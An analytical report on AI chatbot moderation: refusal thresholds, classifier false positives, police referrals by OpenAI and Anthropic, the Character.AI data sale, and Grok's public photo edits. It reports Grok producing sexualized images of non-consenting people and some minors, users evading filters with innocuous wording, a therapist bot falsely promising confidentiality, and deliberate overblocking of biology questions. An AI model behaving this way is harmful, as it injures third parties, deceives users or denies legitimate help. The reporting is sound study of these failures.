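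A model's strictness can also change between releases. *RAW* (2026) examined real chat logs from older models and sorted the messages by risk score. Among the riskiest tenth, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11% of messages, a later Turbo version 42% and the January 2024 Turbo version 26%. Some of those refusals were surely right, and the versions did not receive identical messages. Still, an app developer who tested a product on one version could not have assumed that the next would refuse at the same rate.

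### Choosing which mistakes to make

A company that wants to minimize total harm should block content when the expected harm of allowing it is greater than the expected harm of blocking it. If q is the probability that the content is harmful, M the cost of missing harmful content and B the cost of blocking harmless content, this means blocking when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × B. The threshold is therefore:

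q = B / (B + M)

If letting a harmful message through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the classifier should block any message with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and the classifier will block nearly everything on the subject.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at first and sent them to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users but did it because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 switch to the weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index.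 Those tasks are harder and more technical than ordinary chats, so the figure is not an estimate for typical users.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Users could then ask about symptoms and lab results with far fewer interruptions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests, but it doesn't give the share flagged before and after the change. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting slightly more risk.

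Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, but a poor system can make both at once. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports on a study in which ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time, yet was reluctant to answer low-risk ones, such as where people with suicidal thoughts could find the best online resources. A stricter threshold might have stopped more dangerous answers, but it would also have turned away more people looking for help. To reduce both mistakes, such a system needs to get better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

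The people harmed by a filter's mistakes rarely choose its threshold. When the filter blocks a harmless request, the user gets no answer, and an app developer may lose the user. If it misses a threat, it harms the third party who receives the threat. If it misses signs of suicidal intent, the user and their family suffer. The model provider may lose customers or its reputation either way, but it hears much more from blocked users than from third parties.

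Users sometimes pay for the mistake. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that its checks cover files, web results and stored memories as well as the user's own words, so one parent's post about work in a virology lab could change which model answers the forum volunteer. If the biology check blocks a request to Opus 5.5 before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request, and separately for the weaker model's reply. The company says this discourages coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it charges for early blocks only in the categories where false positives are rarest.

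## What happens after content is flagged

Most of the mistakes described so far leave a user without an answer or waste some of their time. Some flags have larger consequences, because people at the company then read the conversation and may close the account or call the police.

### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles signs of violence on ChatGPT. When an account or conversation is flagged, trained staff read the surrounding messages and check how the user has behaved over time. For example, if a user asks how many people a certain bomb would kill, the reviewer might find that the previous 40 messages are chapters of a thriller. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, decide that the user has broken a rule or may commit violence, or pass the case on for closer review.

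ChatGPT's volume produces far too many false flags for people to read, so software must discard or rank nearly all flagged messages before a person gets involved.

The possible outcomes, starting with the mildest, are:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| No action | A reviewer dismisses the flag or gives it low priority |
| Changed answer | ChatGPT replies more cautiously or suggests a crisis service |
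| Warning | OpenAI tells the user about a possible violation and its consequences |
| Ended chat or paused account | ChatGPT ends a chat that shows a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times |
| Restricted or closed account | OpenAI limits or ends access, and may look for the user's other accounts |
| Referral | OpenAI reports the user to the police |

OpenAI considers the law, the severity of the violation and the user's record when it chooses a penalty. It may give the user its reasons, but it doesn't promise to. A user who disagrees can appeal by email or through customer support. OpenAI sets no deadline for its reply and warns that people who misuse the complaints process may face action. A user who doesn't know which message led to a ban will also struggle to explain that message in an appeal.

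When a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate it further and assess the risk using "structured criteria", which OpenAI does not list. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. It consults mental health and behavioral experts on difficult cases. A successful appeal can restore an account.

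This test covers only harm to others. If a user may be at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT directs them to local crisis services. If the user is a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also alert the parent, without letting them read the chat. In April 2026 the company was preparing a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to receive alerts.

The procedure fits a person typing into ChatGPT better than it fits the forum volunteer. Suppose one of her 200 posts is a father's threat to kill his ex-wife. If OpenAI's reviewers saw the export, they might mistake her for the author of the threat and act against her. They probably couldn't identify the father. The volunteer can look up his forum account and other posts, so she is in a much better position to call the police.

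### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

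O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to determine whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether the case warranted a referral. OpenAI banned the account for violating its policy but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" it then required for a referral.

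O'Leary's letter mentions no disagreement among the staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended going to the police, but the company's leaders overruled them, applying a "higher threshold". If that report is right, the automatic check worked and reviewers recognized the danger, so a better classifier would not have changed the outcome.

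Those reviewers did not know some of what is now public, including that the user would carry out an attack. OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary doesn't say when the attacker opened that account or what it contained, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have changed the decision. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it failed in this case.

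Mother Jones (2026) reports that local police had previously known of other worrying behavior by the attacker. A reviewer who sees only a chat doesn't have that history. This is the best argument for a referral in June 2025, since messages that seemed ambiguous to OpenAI might have looked more serious to officers who already knew the person. But the officers might also have found no legal grounds to act. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. OpenAI could have warned the police, but it is much harder to know whether a warning would have prevented the shooting.

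The test itself is a separate problem, because an attack eight months away is hardly imminent in the ordinary sense. OpenAI may therefore have applied its old rule correctly and still made a bad decision. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under its newer criteria. But OpenAI's April statement still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, so the company must now either interpret "imminent" more loosely or infer the risk from less explicit evidence.

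In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town. He said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The family of a seriously injured girl has sued OpenAI for negligence.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary dates the work on new referral criteria to "several months" before her letter, so at least some of it probably began before the attack. OpenAI brought in mental health, behavioral and police experts and stopped requiring users to have spelled out their plans before it made a referral. She does not mention rechecking accounts OpenAI had closed under the older criteria. A timely recheck could have brought the June account back to the reviewers' attention.

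The letter also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated flagging. Those thresholds matter because human reviewers never see a conversation that the software fails to flag, so they could miss an attacker even if their own criteria were excellent.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about one for every 5 million users. It made far fewer of these referrals than reports of child sexual abuse material, which the law requires, but the number is large compared with government requests for the contents of chats. OpenAI received 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI may therefore bring a user's messages to the attention of the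 police without being asked.

According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter. It is therefore unknown whether referrals have increased since the Tumbler Ridge attack, or by how much. The company also didn't break down the referrals by country or type of threat, or disclose how many led to arrests or charges.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazil held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from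 his son.

The Brazilian case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Fifty-four days before August 13 falls in June, so OpenAI must have made that referral before the quarter it was reporting on. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it could affect the case considerably, because the replies can change what a message means. For example, a user who asks "And then what do I do with the body?" may be responding to the chatbot's proposal for a murder mystery.

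Under the changes announced in October, ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). It won't reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how attacks affected the victims and how to spot warning signs. Teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

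The limits on past attacks apply regardless of why someone asks, even if the details are available elsewhere online. For translation and summaries, by contrast, OpenAI gives weight to the fact that other tools could do the same job. A criminologist who wants to compare attacks will have to use something else, but OpenAI doesn't have to guess which users are criminologists.

Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats automatically if someone appears to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. On December 9, OpenAI announced in-chat warnings and temporary account pauses, which it developed with Moonshot, a violence-prevention organization.

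These measures let the company respond to a worrying conversation before it closes the account or calls the police. They also make mistakes less harmful. If ChatGPT wrongly ends a novelist's chat, she may be annoyed, but she loses only that conversation. A pause may give an angry person time to calm down, but it may also send him to another chatbot whose operator knows nothing about his earlier messages. A permanent ban has the same weakness. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the attacker's account without telling anyone who could have kept watching her.

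### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic also reports users to the police. Its best-documented cases are from San Francisco in August 2026 and Florida in September.

In the San Francisco case, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on reporting by The San Francisco Standard. An Anthropic spokesperson said its safeguards process was "working as intended". The man told the newspaper he had been joking. As of September 4, the police had not arrested him.

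The Florida case moved faster. At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, a 30-year-old woman told Claude she was going to shoot up the local sheriff's office, and early the next morning she said she had a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026, Gizmodo) reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages and human reviewers then judged them serious enough to report. Deputies arrested her at home, according to both Dellinger and *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). She faces a felony charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude like a diary.

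Anthropic had been watching for threats before these cases. In July it told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks worrying behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process". The Journal also found, according to The American Prospect, that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents reported to the police. Some of those incidents may have begun outside Claude.

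According to the Anthropic support pages that Dellinger quotes, the company may disclose user data without legal process if it believes there is an emergency that may cause "imminent physical harm or death" and that disclosing the data immediately may prevent it. The Florida report fits this wording fairly well. The San Francisco report is harder to reconcile with it, because more than three days passed between the threat and the call. Anthropic may have spent that time identifying the man, or perhaps nobody read the messages until after the weekend.

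Brinsa objects that Anthropic explains in its policies what it may do, but not who decides, how fast or by what threshold. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case. OpenAI has published more about its steps, but a user of either product would struggle to predict which sentence would lead to a police report.

In San Francisco, Anthropic was also judging a threat against its own chief executive, from a man who claimed to have a rifle. That gave the company good reason to act, but also a personal stake in how seriously to take his words. According to The American Prospect, Anthropic then refused to show the police his messages, citing internal policy. This protected some of his privacy, but officers had to assess him from the company's description of what he had written. The authorities in the Brazilian lawyer's account also had to work from an incomplete conversation.

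### The people who read the chats

A referral depends on someone reading the relevant conversation in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

If software sent reviewers just one message in 100,000, at the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, they would receive 26,000 a day. At five minutes each, one person could review 96 in an eight-hour shift, so OpenAI would need about 270 reviewers on duty every day. With 30 reviewers, it could send them only one message in about 900,000. The number of staff therefore helps determine the real threshold for human review, whatever the written policy requires. If the company lowers the threshold without hiring anyone, the queue gets longer and an urgent threat may wait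 behind hundreds of harmless messages, such as song lyrics.

Reviewers also depend on what the company chooses to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it did not see how many disturbing conversations there were.

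Staff may also disagree with the rules they apply. AI Law Wiki (2026) summarizes a May report in which unnamed sources said OpenAI employees had raised alarms about users' violent plans that the company had not reported. The summary is second-hand and gives no number of cases, but it is consistent with the account that staff were overruled over Tumbler Ridge.

Better review means more strangers read private conversations. One alarming sentence may expose an hour of personal disclosures to a reviewer. The conversation may also contain secrets about other people, such as a sister's abortion or a friend's debts, who never agreed to share them. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must follow confidentiality and data protection rules. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak, but they do less for someone who objects to a stranger reading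 the conversation at all.

People also read chats for reasons other than safety review. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' messages to improve OpenAI's models. Some of the messages included sensitive personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, focused on whether users knew about this, and cited a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court that the company collecting the data is responsible for telling them.

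Reading a chat to improve a product is much harder to justify than reading one that may reveal a planned murder. But users have trouble separating the two practices. Someone who learns that contractors read ordinary chats may trust the company less when it promises that safety reviewers see only what they need.

### Where to set the threshold for a referral

Suppose 2,000 alarming accounts reach the last stage of review in a quarter, and five belong to people who will attack someone (these numbers are invented). If the company reports every account, it warns the police about all five attackers but also sends officers to 1,995 people who won't attack anyone. If it reports only the 200 accounts with the most explicit messages, it might warn the police about three attackers and send officers to 197 people who won't. Whether the second policy is better depends on what the police do when they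 arrive and how many attacks their visits prevent.

Supporters of a low threshold can point out that a referral is a request for the police to investigate. The police can check whether a person owns a gun or has threatened a neighbor, but a chatbot company usually can't. A person planning an attack also has little reason to give ChatGPT the address and date. If the company waits for those details, it will miss people whose messages show only an obsession with violence.

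The weakness of this argument is that a company does not control what happens after it reports someone. Depending on the town, a report might lead to a quiet conversation on the doorstep or to armed officers. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after a report that passed through two governments. He may have been a danger to his son, but a system that reports many more people will also put some harmless ones through something similar. Those most at risk include people who write violent fiction, make bad jokes or go through a mental health crisis.

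A low threshold could also make people less candid. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before he tells a doctor. If he expects a police report, he may say nothing, or use an unmonitored model on his own computer. ChatGPT then can't steer him toward help, and reviewers get no warning. This effect is plausible, but the cases so far provide no evidence of how large it is. It is also partly due to publicity, because news of the Florida arrest may discourage people whom Anthropic would never report.

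A high threshold for reporting spares most of these people, but it puts potential victims, such as the families in Tumbler Ridge, at more risk. Companies also have little experience from which to learn the right threshold, since Mother Jones notes that only a few attacks of this kind have occurred. One terrible case can persuade a company to report far more people, and one well-publicized wrongful arrest could persuade it to report fewer.

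Neither OpenAI's referral count nor the accounts of Anthropic's cases include an error rate, and one would be hard to calculate even with the full case files. An arrest does not prove that someone would have attacked, because the threat itself can be a crime, as in Florida. If no attack follows a report, the report may still have been correct, because the police visit may have prevented the attack. Investigators usually discover a missed attacker only after an attack, when they search for old accounts.

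OpenAI could publish useful figures, such as how many referrals the police closed without finding evidence of a plan, how much time passed between a flag and a report, and how many known attackers had accounts that it had reviewed but not referred. It has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo notes that OpenAI has committed to sharing "meaningful findings" and supporting data but has not listed the measurements it will include.

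## Chatbot content that other people can see

Some chatbot features make content visible to other people. Users can create a bot for strangers to talk to, publish a picture to a feed or share a link to a chat. On the social network X, they can also ask xAI's chatbot Grok to reply in a public thread.

A bad reply in a private chat often harms the user who reads it, but public content often harms someone else, such as a woman whose photo a stranger has altered. The stranger got what he asked for, so he has no reason to complain, and the woman may not know the picture exists.

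| Design | What the company can check before publication | What it may learn only from a complaint | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot or character that a user writes | Name, greeting, instructions and attached files | What the bot writes in a particular conversation | Hide the bot from a store, restrict access or delete it |
| Feed or shared link | The finished text or image | Whether the people in it agreed, and where copies have gone | Keep the item out of the feed or disable the link |
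| Assistant that replies in public | The request, the original picture and the reply, in the seconds before posting | Whether the person in the picture agreed | Block some requests, limit who can make them or delete the reply |

### Bots that users write

A company can check a character's definition before anyone talks to the character, but it can't check conversations that haven't happened yet. A character described as a warm and patient therapist would pass almost any check. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". The promise was false because the company stores the chats, but only a check on the reply or a complaint could have caught it.

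The company also has to repeat its check whenever a creator edits a bot. Otherwise someone could get a recipe assistant approved and then rewrite it to insult a classmate by name.

OpenAI can restrict access to a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with their own instructions) or restrict its presence in the GPT Store. Removing a bot from the store stops strangers from coming across it there, but people who already have its address can presumably still use it. That would be enough for a crude party game among friends, but not for a bot that impersonates a real teacher. If an outsider reports a bot, OpenAI says it will tell them "as appropriate" whether it acted.

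Harrison Dupré (2026), in Futurism, describes the early Character.AI as free-wheeling, with founders who thought users should decide what it was for. In *Community Safety Updates* (2024), Character.AI said it screened characters with blocklists (lists of banned content) and removed those that broke its rules, on its own initiative and after user reports. A blocklist can catch a character named after a school shooter, but it is little use against a therapist character whose description contains nothing objectionable.

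In 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company describing its measures as "more conservative than our peers". The ban meant the company didn't have to judge which characters were suitable for minors, but it depended on knowing which users were under 18. In 2026 the company announced that it would monitor conversations more closely, give more help to users who mention self-harm, and let users block one another. By then it had settled lawsuits from several families.

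### The sale of Character.AI's accounts and chats

On October 12, 2026, the company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware and prepared to sell its assets, which included its users' private conversations. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), 39 states, Washington, D.C., and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on which data the company could sell, and on what terms. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one.

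The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed the day before Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million for the app and its user data, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment company Octave Advisors was behind the firm. The deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

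The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). By their count, the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. It included chats, IP addresses, locations and "risk scores". If those scores came from safety checks, a mistaken flag about a user could pass to the new owner too.

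The winning bid at the auction in early December was more than $32 million, which still needs the court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

That exception removes the most alarming part of the sale, but it leaves about 19 million American accounts in the sale. Some probably belong to teenagers who gave a false age when they signed up. The chats also contain secrets about other people, who never agreed to Character.AI's privacy policy or to a sale.

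### Feeds and shared links

When a user publishes a picture to a feed, the company can inspect the finished picture before others see it. It has time to do this because few people mind if a post appears an hour late. OpenAI uses automated checks and human review to decide what appears in its Explore feed, and ranks posts by age, likes and compliance with the law and OpenAI's rules. Users can choose not to publish there.

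A company can reasonably apply stricter rules to a public feed than to a private chat. A novelist may need a bloody murder scene for her draft, but people scrolling through a feed did not ask to see it. However, a check before publication can't establish consent, because a picture of a woman in a swimsuit looks the same whether she or her former boyfriend published it.

A shared link is harder to supervise because the company can't tell in advance how many people will see it. Suppose the forum volunteer sends two other moderators a link to her chat, and the summary quotes a post containing another mother's home address. If one of them puts the link on the forum, every member can read the address. OpenAI can disable the link, but only after somebody notices the problem, and doing so won't remove any screenshots people have taken.

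### How Grok came to publish altered photos

A company has the least time to check a chatbot's content when the chatbot replies in public. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) gives the fullest official account of how this went wrong at X. Users could reach Grok through its own app and website, through a chatbot built into X, or by tagging the @Grok account in a thread. Images from the app, the website and the built-in chatbot stayed private unless the user shared a link, but @Grok's replies in public threads were public by default.

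@Grok had been able to edit images since about April 2025. In July xAI gave it a new model that was better at preserving a person's face. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

A user could tag @Grok in a reply to someone's photo with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered photo in the same thread. Nobody asked the woman in the photo for her consent. The user had no chance to see the result and reconsider before it was public, so any check had to happen between the request and the reply.

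*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts from the last week of December that mentioned @Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling Grok had not written the original post. People therefore mostly used Grok in threads that others had started, but the figures include ordinary questions, so they don't show what share of edited photos belonged to somebody else. Some teenagers asked Grok for a harmless picture of themselves, for example as a ballerina, and strangers replied demanding sexual versions.

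Interest surged on December 31, after Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

### How many images were sexual

Three groups estimated the share of sexualized images, using different samples and definitions.

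| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues, for The New York Times | 525,000 from January 1–7 | Sexual images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | Random sample of 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million over 11 days |
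| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%, with no estimated total |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The second model was apparently OpenAI's moderation classifier, since the article links to the classifier's guide. They got the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

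CCDH, a nonprofit that studies online hate, estimated that Grok put 3,002,712 sexualized images on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. An AI-assisted analysis labeled 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualized, and CCDH applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million. CCDH also labeled 101 of the sampled images as likely to show children, which gives an estimate of 23,338 in total.

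The 3 million figure is an estimate of sexualized images, not victims. CCDH included swimwear in its definition and did not look at users' requests. The estimate therefore mixes altered photos of real people with pictures that Grok made from text alone, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. It would also include a bikini picture that a user requested of himself.

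The estimate for children is much less certain because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud examined the images by hand and found a lower rate, with 30 out of 20,000 showing young women or girls in minimal attire. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images. His sample ended before the busiest days, so it doesn't refute CCDH's figure, but the true number could be well outside the 19,000 to 28,000 range.

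Others have repeated the estimates less carefully. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least 23,000" CSAM images, but CCDH's figure was a central estimate of sexualized images, not a minimum count of illegal ones. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed against xAI in January, takes its figures of 4.4 million images, 41% and 65% from the Times article, so it is not separate evidence of the volume. ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes* presents 41% to 65% as a range, though the lower figure covers only women and the higher one everyone.

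These figures cover only images on X. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for its app and website, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many more people were undressed by users there.

### What xAI changed and whether it worked

X and xAI told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on December 28. They began searching for offending images and took action against some of the users. On January 8 they limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. xAI said that it also blocked @Grok that day from making sexualized images of identifiable people, and that it extended the block to the rest of Grok on January 14.

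X announced its rules on January 14. DW quotes the company as saying that @Grok would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. X also announced location-based blocks where such content is illegal.

| Date | Tester | Part of Grok | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 13–14 | AI Forensics | @Grok on X | Less than 10% of images showed people in minimal attire |
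| January 14–16 | Reuters | Grok chatbot | Sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests |
| January 27–28 | Reuters | Grok chatbot | Sexualized images in response to 29 of 43 requests |
| June | WIRED | Public links on Grok's website | Dozens of sexualized images and videos among hundreds of links |

*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that the sexual share of images fell from 53% to below 10%. This is good evidence that xAI did more than add a paywall, which would reduce the number of images but wouldn't by itself reduce the sexual share this much. Most of the fall also seems to have come before the announcement of January 14. Conger and colleagues found that the public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

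The restrictions were much less effective outside the public threads. AI Forensics found that Grok's app and website could still produce nudity and sexual acts. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes the Reuters test, in which nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and told Grok that the people pictured had not consented. In 17 of the first 45 successful attempts, they also said they would use the image to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

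The success rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds, but with so few requests the difference could be chance. These results are hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that it had extended the block to all of Grok on January 14, though a rule may exist in policy or even in code and still fail most of the time.

WIRED's review in June shows how shared links can partly undo a fix. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that some of the images were photorealistic. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), some images became unavailable after WIRED asked about them, and X removed some posts. WIRED did not measure how common such links were, but it found them without access to xAI's systems, so xAI could have found them too.

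X told the commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give the starting figure. A very large number remained if X was counting from the millions of images in early January, though the problem may have been much smaller if it was comparing quieter months.

### xAI's explanation

X and xAI say they never intended Grok to make these images and had safeguards in place from the start. They blame "adversarial users" who got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) describes X's first official response as a warning to users without an apology for Grok. In July, xAI sued a user for allegedly making CSAM with Grok.

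X repeated the argument in November, when Oregon and Virginia sued its parent company, SpaceX. X said the people responsible were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

Circumvention explains only part of the episode. Some users did look for ways around the rules, and the companies are right that those users chose to humiliate people. But in Bouchaud's examples, users wrote what they wanted, and the Reuters reporters even told the chatbot why it should refuse. More than ten days passed between the first alarm and the main technical changes, a response the commissioner did not consider prompt.

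The original safeguards were poorly suited to photo editing. xAI described classifiers that looked for key words such as "child", and hash lists of known abuse images. A request to "put her in a bikini" contains no such word, even if the photo it refers to shows a ten-year-old. A picture newly made by Grok would not be on a list of known images. The system needed to judge the photo and the request together, then check the result before posting it.

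Berger Montague's complaint adds that xAI's published instructions told Grok it had no restrictions on adult sexual content unless other instructions set some. This fits what users saw but doesn't show which instructions the image editor received.

xAI had also underestimated the effect of publishing automatically. It assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not of @Grok, because in its view the account only combined two existing services, making an image and posting it. It rated the occasional creation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk. The combination was what mattered, because it gave each altered photo an audience that often included the person's friends and followers.

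By June, xAI had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing, and had further restricted free accounts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the companies had still not shown that the safeguards worked. The companies rejected its recommendation to suspend Grok's image tool in the meantime, but promised quarterly reports and yearly outside audits. Regulators in Europe and elsewhere have opened their own cases.

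### When the injured person is not the user

KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes four people who are suing xAI. One woman posted a clothed photo of herself on X on January 2, found Grok's altered version the next day and reported it. Another plaintiff says Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days. Each stranger's request therefore gave her another image to find and report.

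These two used X, but neither had asked Grok for anything. A third plaintiff is not alleged to have used X. She says her father used Grok to make sexual images from photos of her as a child, and that she learned about them only after his arrest. He had not posted them on X, so she could not have found them there.

Removal after a complaint is also slow and incomplete. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still available on X on January 15. Even after X deleted a post, people could open the image through its direct URL. A company that deletes a post also has to delete the image file and search for other copies. Otherwise, a victim whose complaint succeeds may have to file another.

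An opt-out setting would help some people on X, but not someone whose photo comes from a school yearbook. A checkbox confirming consent would not help much either, since the people most willing to make these images are also willing to lie. A firm limit on sexual edits to photos of real people protects third parties better than any complaint form. It would also block a few adults who want such pictures of themselves, because Grok cannot reliably tell them from someone using a stranger's photo.

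## How contracts divide responsibility

xAI blames users for the photos that Grok altered, and its terms of service turn that blame into a legal obligation. Everyone who opens a chatbot account accepts a contract of this kind. It usually comes with a usage policy, which lists what people may not do with the product. It may also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the company's costs if an outsider sues it over something the user did.

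A contract binds only the people who agree to it, and courts don't always enforce it even against them. It can settle who pays in a dispute between a model provider and an app developer, but it doesn't bind a woman whose photo a stranger uploaded, because she never signed it.

### What users and app developers accept

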